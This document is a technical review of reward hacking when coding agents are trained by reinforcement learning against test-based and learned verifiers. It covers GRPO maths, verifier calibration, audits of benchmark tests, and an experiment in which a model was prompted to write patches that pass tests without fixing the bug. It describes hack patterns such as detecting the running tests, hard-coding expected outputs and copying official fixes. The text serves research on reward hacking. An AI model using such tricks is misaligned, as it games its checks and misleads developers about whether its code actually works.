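# Reward hacking in verifier-based training of coding agents

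## Coding agents, graders and reward hacking

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, runs commands, edits files and submits a code change, called a patch. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader, usually called a verifier, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training then makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. Test-based verifiers run tests on the patched code and report pass or fail. Learned verifiers are models that score the patch or the record of the whole attempt, usually without running the tests.

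Both kinds of grader make mistakes. The training update depends only on the reward, so it reinforces whatever the agent did to get that reward, whether the agent fixed the bug or did something the grader wrongly accepted. Reward hacking means getting reward without doing the intended task.

### One bug report, from issue to grade

An issue (a bug report) in the repository of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, describes a crash in the function `kernS`. Given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, the function reads a variable that has no value yet. SymPy's developers fixed the function and, in the same pull request (a proposed change to the repository), added a test that checks that `kernS` returns the expected expression for that text. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report and the test as an example of a well-made task.

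Engineers turn such a case into a task for an agent by undoing the fix. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software splits the merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packs it into a container, a self-contained copy of everything the program needs to run. A script in the container must return "fail" on the buggy code and "pass" once the developers' fix is applied. Meeting this requirement proves that the tests can distinguish the original bug from the official fix, but it proves much less about how they will judge the many other patches an agent might submit.

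The agent receives the issue text and the old repository, but not the tests. It might search for `kernS`, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines and rerun the example before submitting its patch. The trajectory is the full record of its messages, commands, tool outputs and patch. Pan, Wang and colleagues collected 491 successful trajectories on tasks of this form in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). These trajectories averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

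Two sets of tests then grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests, including the new `kernS` test, fail on the unrepaired code and pass once the developers' fix is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something else. The patch counts as resolving the issue only if it passes every test in both sets. In the simplest reward scheme, the reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

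The `kernS` task belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers ought to keep out of training. Pan and colleagues built their training tasks on the same pattern from other repositories. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 manually checked tasks. OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, which draws on 12 Python repositories. Three people examined each task, and a single severe objection was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The screeners judged whether the description was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a free-form comment field. Inclusion in SWE-bench Verified is therefore better evidence that a task's tests accept correct patches than that they reject incorrect ones.

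*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the official fixes or task texts from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, though much of the research on verifiers relies on it.

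### From grades to an update

A common way to turn grades into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model in training, which specialists call the policy, makes several attempts at the same task. These attempts form a sampling group. The verifier gives each a reward *r*, and the algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, its standing relative to the rest of the group:

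advantage = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent tries the `kernS` task four times and passes once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the passing attempt's tokens and lowers that of the failing attempts' tokens, within limits that stop the policy from moving too far in one step. GRPO uses the group's average as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas an older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model to make that estimate. Real groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16.

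In this basic form of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If a nineteen-turn trajectory ends in a pass, training reinforces all its steps equally, including any useless habits or shortcuts along with the sound diagnosis. If all four attempts fail, or all four pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most often when tasks are too easy or too hard for the policy, and when its attempts have become too similar.

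### Why anyone replaces the tests

The first reason is that tests are scarce. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) surveyed resolved issues in GitHub projects with more than 500 stars. The paper reports in its introduction that 28.11% of the issues have tests, but in its background section that 28.11% have none. Even if the second figure is the correct one, more than a quarter of the issues have no tests.

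Tests are also slow to set up and run. Pan and colleagues began with 64,689 issues from 358 repositories and ended with 2,438 usable tasks from 11 of them. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and the container images fill 6 terabytes. During training, hundreds of containers may have to run at once, and Xu and colleagues report that the containers tend to crash at peak load. Their learned verifier takes about a second per patch, while testing takes minutes.

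*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test result cannot separate two successful attempts from each other, or two failed ones. Under GRPO, this produces the tie described above. A verifier with a continuous score breaks the tie, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. For example, if four failed attempts score 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The last attempt receives strong reinforcement even though the verifier rates it as very probably wrong. Whether this helps depends on whether the small differences in score reflect progress towards a repair or something that merely accompanies high scores.

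For reasoning tasks, including programming problems with predefined test cases, *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards. It avoided learned reward models because it considered them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Competition problems come with tests, but most repository issues lack good ones, so a developer of coding agents who makes the same choice loses far more training data.

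### What a learned verifier sees

In the narrowest setup, the verifier receives only the issue and one patch. This takes little compute and works with any agent's output, but a patch shows little of the code that depends on it. Xu and colleagues attributed advanced language models' failures at judging patches to this missing context.

A trajectory verifier reads the whole attempt. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, fine-tuned a language model to answer YES or NO to the question of whether an attempt was correct, and took the score from the probabilities of the two answers:

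score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. The trajectory supplies context that the patch lacks, such as the files the agent opened and the errors it encountered. It also contains the agent's own account of its work and, as Xu and colleagues object, ties the verifier to one agent's style of interaction.

For web pages and other visual work, the judge in *The Verification Horizon* receives a rubric (a checklist averaging 25.9 items per task), the source code and screenshots of the finished page. Screenshots cannot show what happens after a click, so the Qwen team also built an interactive judge, in which a planner writes a list of user actions, a browser carries them out, and a model scores the recorded behaviour. Rubrics can also be used to judge bug fixes, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026)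 reports that a simple combination of rubrics and generated tests can do better than either alone.

Group-wise verification gives the verifier several candidate patches for one issue at once, so that each provides context for the others, whereas point-wise verification judges each patch alone. Xu and colleagues trained R4P, a group-wise verifier that reads four patches and identifies the correct ones. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no separate judge. The policy in training compares its own trajectories, but only those from the same task with the same test outcome.

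Verifiers that replace tests at grading time still depend on tests for their training labels. Pan and colleagues, Shum and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all labelled their verifiers' training examples by running tests. A wrong patch that passed those tests was labelled correct in the training data.

The word "group" now has two meanings. A sampling group is the set of attempts whose rewards GRPO compares, though the verifier may have scored each one separately. In group-wise verification, a group is the set of patches that share one prompt, and they may come from different agents. The two sets can differ. If a policy makes eight attempts and the verifier takes four patches at a time, it scores one sampling group in two separate judgements, and GRPO compares scores across them. R4P's training uses both kinds of group. Each prompt contains four patches, and GRPO samples several complete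 verdicts on that prompt and compares them.

### False positives, learned and accidental

In training, a verifier encourages wrong work when it accepts a wrong attempt (a false positive) and discourages correct work when it rejects a correct one (a false negative). The audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests prone to false negatives. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working repair that names its function differently fails.

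The four `kernS` attempts show the second effect. If one of the three failures had passed by mistake, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. The wrong attempt's advantage would rise from −0.58 to +1, and the correct attempt's would fall from +1.73 to +1.

False positives from learned verifiers often involve surface features, which raise an attempt's score without making the code more correct. Jain and colleagues found that their trajectory verifier could rely too much on stylistic features and the agent's stated thoughts, and too little on the final patch.

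A false positive can be an accident. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses the `kernS` bug and submits a patch that handles the reported expression but crashes on similar ones. The new test tries only the reported expression, so the patch may well pass. The agent's training need not have caused this. But if training rewards such patches and narrow repairs become more common from one round to the next, the agent has learned to produce false positives, which is reward hacking. We can't tell the two cases apart from one accepted patch. We have to compare patches over the course of training using a strong check, meaning a test of correctness that is more reliable than the one that gives the reward but takes more resources to run.

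*The Verification Horizon* makes the distinction slightly differently, treating ordinary false positives as the passive result of gaps in the tests and reward hacking as active exploitation by the agent, such as finding the official fix on the internet. In that case the submitted code may be correct, but the attempt is still wrong because the agent copied an answer it was supposed to work out. Even a strong check of the patch would miss the copying, which is visible only in the trajectory.

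Researchers also use "reward hacking" for a problem in training the verifier itself. Some verifiers are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct label. A verifier that guesses "pass" or "fail" on a single patch is right half the time if the labels are balanced, and training then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning preceded the lucky guess. Xu and colleagues mean this problem when they write that group-wise verification reduces reward hacking. In a group of four patches, random guessing labels all four correctly only one time in sixteen. Their reward is the share of correct labels, so a guesser still averages one half but rarely earns the full reward. This argument is about how the verifier learns and does not establish how well the finished verifier withstands an agent that is training against it.

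### Selection and training

One use of a verifier is best-of-k selection, in which the agent makes *k* attempts at a task and submits the one with the highest score. Papers usually class this as test-time scaling. Pan and colleagues used it to raise their agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. Jain and colleagues went from 34.4% with one attempt to 51.0% with 26 by combining a learned verifier with tests written by another model; either method alone levelled off at 42 to 43%. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, so on 13.4% of them the combined verifier selected an incorrect patch when a correct one was available.

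The verifier's other use is to supply the reward in training, where its mistakes can compound. An overrated patch during selection affects only one task, because the agent doesn't change. During training, an overrated patch changes the policy, which then produces more patches that the verifier overrates. Training also uses the scores of all the attempts, including the gaps between them, whereas selection depends only on which attempt ranks first. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at selection, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they were used as training rewards, one supported steady improvement and the other led to a collapse.

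## What a grader's errors do to training, in theory

A little algebra shows how two verifiers can be equally good at selection and yet differ so much as training rewards. Let τ stand for one attempt, *r*(τ) for the verifier's score, and *c*(τ) for true correctness, which is 1 if the attempt does the intended task and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the policy produces the attempt is π(τ), and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make the attempt more likely. E means the average over the policy's attempts at a task. In the simplest policy-gradient method, Shum and colleagues compare two updates:

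update from the verifier = E[ *r*(τ) ∇ log π(τ) ]

update from true correctness = E[ *c*(τ) ∇ log π(τ) ]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part that comes from the verifier's mistakes:

difference = E[ (*r*(τ) − *c*(τ)) ∇ log π(τ) ]

Probabilities sum to one, so making some attempts more likely makes others less likely, and the average of ∇ log π(τ) is zero. An error that is the same for every attempt, such as adding 0.2 to every score, therefore doesn't change the average update. But if the verifier adds 0.2 only to attempts whose final message claims success, the error pushes the model towards writing such messages. With a pass-or-fail verifier, *r* − *c* is +1 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative, so training raises the true success rate plus the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives.

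Reward hacking is older than coding agents. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues call a substitute reward hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while earning less of the intended reward. In experiments with learned reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the loss of intended reward grew as optimisation became stronger (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

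### Random and systematic errors

Some verifier errors only slow training down. Suppose a verifier accepts any correct attempt with 90% probability and any wrong one with 20% probability. If *c* is the probability that an attempt is correct, its expected score is 0.2 + 0.7*c*. The constant 0.2 doesn't affect the expected update, which is 0.7 times the ideal one and in the same direction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) summarise similar earlier theory in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*: with random errors, learning can succeed as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

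Real verifiers tend to err on particular kinds of attempt, which the policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues planted random and systematic errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems and used it to train models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. With an error-free verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors and systematic false negatives delayed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

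Systematic false positives did more damage. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen trigger word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off below that of the error-free run. When the trigger was "python", the model began to write code-like text followed by arbitrary results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Training collapses if a common trigger tends to appear in poor answers and plateaus if it tends to appear in good ones. Rare triggers that appeared in poor answers tended to disappear during training.

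The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the true value, training plateaued. When it accepted them on only one side, it made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that had plateaued, but a collapsing run needed one at every second step. These results come from one arithmetic task with errors deliberately added to the verifier, so they show that these outcomes can occur, but not how often they occur in code.

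### Best-of-k, ranking and calibration

Shum and colleagues trace bad updates to three measurable faults in a learned verifier. The first is a failure of best-of-k selection, in which the highest-scoring of *k* attempts is wrong. In training, that attempt would receive the largest weight. They call its contribution dominant, but it needn't be under the simple update above. If four attempts score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 and only the first is wrong, it carries about a quarter of the total weight. Under GRPO, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the wrong attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58. The paper suggests that its analysis extends simply to GRPO, but this example shows that the normalisation can greatly change how much each attempt contributes.

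Their second measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. They argue that a share 1 − AUC of these pairs pushes the policy in the wrong direction. However, they compute AUC over 16,000 trajectories pooled from 500 tasks, so most pairs combine attempts at different tasks, which GRPO never compares. A verifier could therefore get a high AUC just by recognising which tasks are easy.

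The third measure is calibration. A verifier is calibrated if 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the scores and the fraction of attempts that are correct, computed here by sorting scores into ten bins. Shum and colleagues claim that the expected update from a calibrated verifier equals the update from true correctness.

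A simple counterexample refutes this. Suppose the policy solves a task 30% of the time and the verifier gives every attempt a score of 0.3. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the attempts it scores at 0.3 are correct. But a constant score has no effect on the update, so the expected gradient is zero, while the gradient of true correctness generally isn't. The proof goes wrong where it replaces *c* by its average at a given score, although *c* is multiplied by ∇ log π(τ), which differs between attempts with that score. For a calibrated verifier, the exact shortfall is:

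update from true correctness − update from the verifier = E[ Cov( *c*, ∇ log π | *r* ) ]

The covariance on the right measures whether, among attempts with the same score, the correct ones differ from the wrong ones in ways the policy can learn. It is zero if the score already captures every such difference, but in the counterexample the score captures none of them.

A verifier can do well on both calibration and AUC and still provide no training signal for GRPO. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every attempt at an easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at a hard one has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.90. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and this verifier gives all of those the same score, so their advantages are all zero.

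Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving a perfect verifier's scores gives correct attempts 0.5 and wrong ones 0. If half the attempts are correct, the calibration error is 0.25, yet GRPO's advantages are unchanged because the normalisation cancels the factor. Without normalisation, halving the scores cuts the variance of the update to a quarter, which contradicts the appendix's further claim that miscalibration always increases that variance.

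A verifier used for training therefore has to be calibrated both for attempts that have a feature the policy can change and for attempts that lack it. Suppose half the attempts scored at 0.7 are careful repairs, of which 90% are correct, and half are plausible-looking patches with long explanations, of which 50% are correct. Overall, 70% are correct, so the verifier passes the calibration test. But both kinds get the same score, so training does not favor the careful repairs. If training shifts the mix until 90% of these attempts are plausible-looking patches, only 54% are correct, and the verifier is no longer calibrated even though it has not changed. A test for this would measure calibration separately for attempts with and without a suspected surface feature, and repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

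AUC and calibration error remain useful warning signs. Shum and colleagues' failing verifier was worse on both, but it was also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show which fault caused the collapse.

### How strongly GRPO reinforces a hack

With a test-based verifier, the reinforcement that a wrongly accepted attempt receives depends on how many of the other attempts pass. Suppose *k* of the *K* attempts in a sampling group pass, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is *k*/*K*, so each pass lies (*K* − *k*)/*K* above it. The variance, using the common convention of dividing by *K* − 1, is *k*(*K* − *k*) ÷ (*K*(*K* − 1)). Dividing the distance from the mean by the square root of the variance gives

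advantage of a pass = √( (*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) ÷ (*K* *k*) )

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, derive this formula for any pair of pass and fail rewards, since the gap between them cancels out. The `kernS` example divided by *K* instead of *K* − 1, which makes the advantages about 3% larger in a group of 16. For *K* = 16, the values are as follows.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum over all passes |
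|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |

In a group of 16 attempts, a hack that is the only pass gets fifteen times the reinforcement of a hack among fifteen passes. Hacks are the only pass mainly on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed. Suppose a shortcut appears in 2% of attempts on every task, while honest repairs succeed 60% of the time on easy tasks and 1% of the time on hard ones. On an easy task, about ten of the 16 attempts pass, so a hack typically gets an advantage of about 0.75, and hacks make up only 3% of passes. On a hard task, a hack is usually the only pass and gets an advantage of 3.75, and hacks make up two-thirds of passes. Without the hack, most of these hard-task groups would have contained only failures and produced no update.

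GRPO gives a rare correct solution the same large advantage as a rare false positive, which is a reason to want this behaviour on hard tasks. It also penalizes correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject. If 15 of 16 attempts pass and the tests wrongly reject the other, that correct repair receives an advantage of −3.75. An isolated false negative therefore does the most harm when nearly all other attempts pass.

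A passing attempt gets the largest advantage when it is the only pass in its group, but the group's total push is greatest when half the attempts pass. Eight hacks that pass in one group receive a total advantage of 7.75. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, and in those a lone pass gets about 1.9 times the advantage of one of eight passes, instead of about 3.9 times. With more than two reward levels, such as an extra penalty for malformed answers, a pass's advantage may not fall steadily as *k* rises. Li and colleagues use the formula to decide where to spend a limited number of strong checks.

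For learned verifiers with continuous scores, they prove that no attempt in a group of 16 can have an advantage above 3.75. An attempt reaches that maximum if the other 15 all get the same score and it scores even slightly higher.

### Errors shared within a group

The attempts in a GRPO group come from the same policy and address the same task, so they may well share whatever the verifier misjudges. The group average may therefore protect less against occasional verifier mistakes than it would if those mistakes were independent.

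In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured the correlation between a verifier's errors on different attempts at the same math problem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered each of 24,998 problems eight times, and the correlation was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight attempts with that correlation give as much information about the verifier's errors as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent attempts.

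The correlation pools easy and hard problems. As Xin acknowledges, differences in difficulty alone can produce a correlation even if errors are independent within each problem. Human reviewers judged only 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 answers, and the correlation doesn't use their judgements. The paper never defines the standard of correctness it uses to count errors in the full set.

There is less evidence from code, but it also suggests that false positives collect on particular tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that passed the tests of tasks in SWE-Gym, the collection that Pan and colleagues built. The study tried to add tests that would reject the wrong patches but accept the official fix and at least one other passing patch. It could add none for 81 tasks, most often because every passing patch except the official fix was wrong.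 Some of these tasks may have had only one or two passing patches, so this result doesn't yield a correlation.

When a grader makes the same error across attempts, the effect depends on which attempts it accepts. If a weak test accepts every attempt in the group, all the rewards are equal and there is no update. If it accepts all the narrow repairs and none of the failures, training reinforces them all, and sampling more attempts only adds more examples of the same mistake.

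*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) shows that shared outcomes can reverse the direction of learning. In its model, the policy chooses between action A, which always gets a reward of 0.9, and action B, which gets 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. A is better on average. If all the B attempts in a group share one outcome, B scores 0.1 higher than A in 80% of groups and 0.9 lower in the other 20%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the sizes of these gaps and leaves only which action scored higher, so the expected update favours B.

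With 64 attempts per group and the two actions equally likely at the start, the expected normalised update towards B is +0.298 when outcomes are shared and −0.079 when they are independent. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.025 in both cases. With eight attempts per group, the normalised update favours B even when outcomes are independent (+0.112).

Gupta devised the model for software that reuses stored tool results, and did not train a language model. The algebra would also apply to a learned verifier that always gives one style of patch 0.9, but gives another style 1 on most tasks and 0 on the rest. Training could then move towards the second style even though its average score is lower.

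### When the hacked share grows

The calculations so far concern a single update, but Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study how the mixture of accepted answers changes over many updates. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automated checks. They divide attempts into correct ones, rejected ones and "hacks", their word for any wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, whether by accident or because the model has learned to exploit it. Let *p* be the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts, and let *q*, the hacked share, be the fraction of accepted attempts that are wrong. The true success rate is *p*(1 − *q*).

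The average reward depends only on the acceptance rate, *p*. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted solutions rises from 20% to 40%, the average reward goes up but the true success rate falls from 40% to 36%. A larger hacked share lowers the true success rate only when its effect outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

To find out when *q* grows, Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of the reward. Write **G**, **H** and **N** for the average of ∇ log π over correct attempts, hacks and rejected attempts. Provided all three kinds occur, the hacked share grows exactly when

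(**H** − **G**) · (**G** − **N**) + *q* |**H** − **G**|² > 0

The first term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, compares two directions. **G** − **N** makes correct attempts more likely relative to rejected ones, and **H** − **G** makes hacks more likely relative to correct attempts. The term is positive if the two directions broadly agree. In code, this might happen if learning to edit the function named in the issue made genuine repairs more likely but increased the likelihood of narrow repairs even more. The term is negative if learning to do the task correctly moves the policy away from hacks.

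The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with *q* if the three averages stay fixed. Hacks already in the mixture contribute to the reward gradient, which makes similar hacks more likely. This can create a feedback loop, but the averages change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth at the next.

The condition is simpler for a policy that chooses among three responses, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2*q*, so the hacked share grows once hacks outnumber correct answers. Neural networks share parameters between responses, so their threshold can be different. Moya and colleagues simulated a small choice problem with starting hacked shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded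 period.

### What the verifier's own feedback cannot correct

Moya and colleagues prove that examining the training record alone can't guarantee that a developer will find the hacks, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, reward, probability and gradient. Suppose two training runs have the same verifier, starting policy and random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Because training doesn't use true correctness, the two runs leave identical records. Any test of the record that reports hacking in the second run would report it just as often in the first, where the report would be false.

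The same argument shows that no correction is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. We can choose two worlds where the hacks in one are the correct answers in the other, so an adjustment that helps in one does harm in the other. Penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point can't provide the guarantee either, because they use no further information about correctness.

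These results concern guarantees that must hold for every notion of correctness compatible with the verifier. Someone who knows what the code should do can rule out many of those notions. Reading a patch, running it on new inputs or applying a strong check all add information, but rerunning the same tests on more attempts does not.

Moya and colleagues add such information through audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction lowers the probability of audited hacks, and it removes any component that would change how fast acceptance is currently growing. Since their model has no false negatives, any probability the hacks lose then goes to correct answers. The theorem assumes that the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards hacks.

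They tested the idea on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only at the end. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. When they audited every accepted answer, correctness rose to 97.2%, and when they audited a quarter of them, it rose to 95.2%.

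The experiment confirms that reward and correctness can diverge almost completely under ordinary GRPO. It is weak evidence of how readily coding agents discover hacks, because the model had learned this one before reinforcement learning began. The theory also assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, but the audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that this is unrealistic for repository tests. When a verifier rejects correct answers, total correctness can fall even while hacks become rarer. Li and colleagues also tried the correction in its original form on a larger model, training all 3 billion parameters in a small coding environment, and the policy collapsed within one step. They had to adapt the correction before they could compare it with their own method.

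## How often wrong code passes the tests

A model can learn to exploit a test suite during training only if some wrong patches pass it. Auditors look for such patches without changing the tests. Some ask a model to write wrong patches on purpose, which gives the share of tasks whose tests a wrong patch can pass. Others re-examine patches from agents that were trying to solve the task, which gives the share of passing patches that are wrong. These rates have different denominators and can differ widely.

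### Most code changes come without tests

An appendix by Xu and colleagues resolves the contradiction over their 28.11% figure, which is the share of pull requests with tests. They collected 610,804 pull requests from 11,854 Python projects, removed those with unsuitable descriptions or sprawling fixes, and then kept the 102,494 that also changed tests. If these make up 28.11% of the pull requests that reached this last step, about 365,000 reached it and 72% had no tests. The figure measures how often developers changed a test file along with a fix, but not how much of the fix's behaviour the tests check.

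### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's two audits of 2026 mostly found tests that reject correct patches, the opposite error. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. In 35.5% of these tasks the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functions that the description never mentions, and 5.1% had other faults. These 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. For example, one pull request to SymPy fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The tests cover all three but the task description covers only one, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

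An audit of tasks that a model fails provides little evidence about how often wrong code passes. If a task's tests accept almost anything, models will usually pass it, so it will seldom be among the 138 audited tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many of these faults again penalise correct work. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

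Low-coverage tests are the relevant category for false positives, because they let incomplete fixes pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks). Both figures are probably too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Matching tests to instructions

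*The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that the Qwen team built to find faulty tasks before training. The judge rates each task on instruction clarity, meaning whether the description tells the agent enough to do the work, and on instruction-test alignment, meaning whether the tests check what the description asks for. Misaligned tests can reject a correct patch because it lacks something the description never mentioned, or accept a patch that ignores the issue because they check something unrelated. The judge is a language-model agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, and the majority of several votes decides the result. Some faulty tasks had descriptions that pointed to private Slack discussions, and others had tests that expected a spelling mistake in the output.

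The team compared the judge's labels with human labels. With three votes, worked examples and the developers' fix, the judge had 100% precision and 83.1% recall for clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall for alignment. If a positive label means a good task, as the label names suggest, about a quarter of the tasks the judge labelled aligned were not. Without the developers' fix, precision and recall for alignment were both 78.7%. The alignment percentages fit a test set with 47 aligned tasks. In that case, with the fix the judge correctly labelled four more tasks as aligned and wrongly labelled three more as aligned, a change too small to prove much.

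The Qwen team then filtered its training tasks with the judge and trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model on them by reinforcement learning. Compared with training on unfiltered tasks, results improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence for filtering, but it doesn't show that false positives had been hurting training. Poor tasks were much more common among tasks that a Qwen model never solved. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail produces no update, so the filter may have helped mainly by avoiding wasted attempts.

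### Searching for wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for false positives directly. Rajan took the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django, and dropped one because the reference patch (the developers' own fix) failed in Rajan's setup. For each of the other 49, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and told it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 patches in which the model had expressed high confidence, and 25 passed, on 14 tasks.

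Fourteen of 49 tasks is 28.6%, the rate Rajan published in the first version of the paper in June 2026. But some of the passing patches were correct. A model told to cheat may still write the real fix, especially when the fix is only a line or two. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the reference. Five matched it except for spacing, comments and trivial wording. For the other 20, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the issue mentions. Two patches matched the reference's results on every input, and 18 differed on at least one. Three tasks had passed only with the real fix, which left 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

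Some of the 18 patches are plainly wrong. One applies the repair only when it detects that particular test functions are running, and another returns the literal value the test expects. Others are debatable. In one Django task, the reference returns an empty result for any empty collection, while the patch does so only for an empty list, the only case mentioned in the issue. A reader of the patches found clear hacks on 8 tasks. Counting only differences on inputs stated in the issue leaves 4 tasks. That count may be one too low, because the script recorded an Astropy patch's difference as lying outside the issue, although the notes on the patch describe a changed result on the issue's own example.

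Rajan later repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the reference patch.

| Attacker | Saw part of the reference | What counts | Tasks out of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Yes | Any passing patch | 14 | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4 | Yes | Differs from the reference on some input | 11 | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | Yes | A reader calls it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
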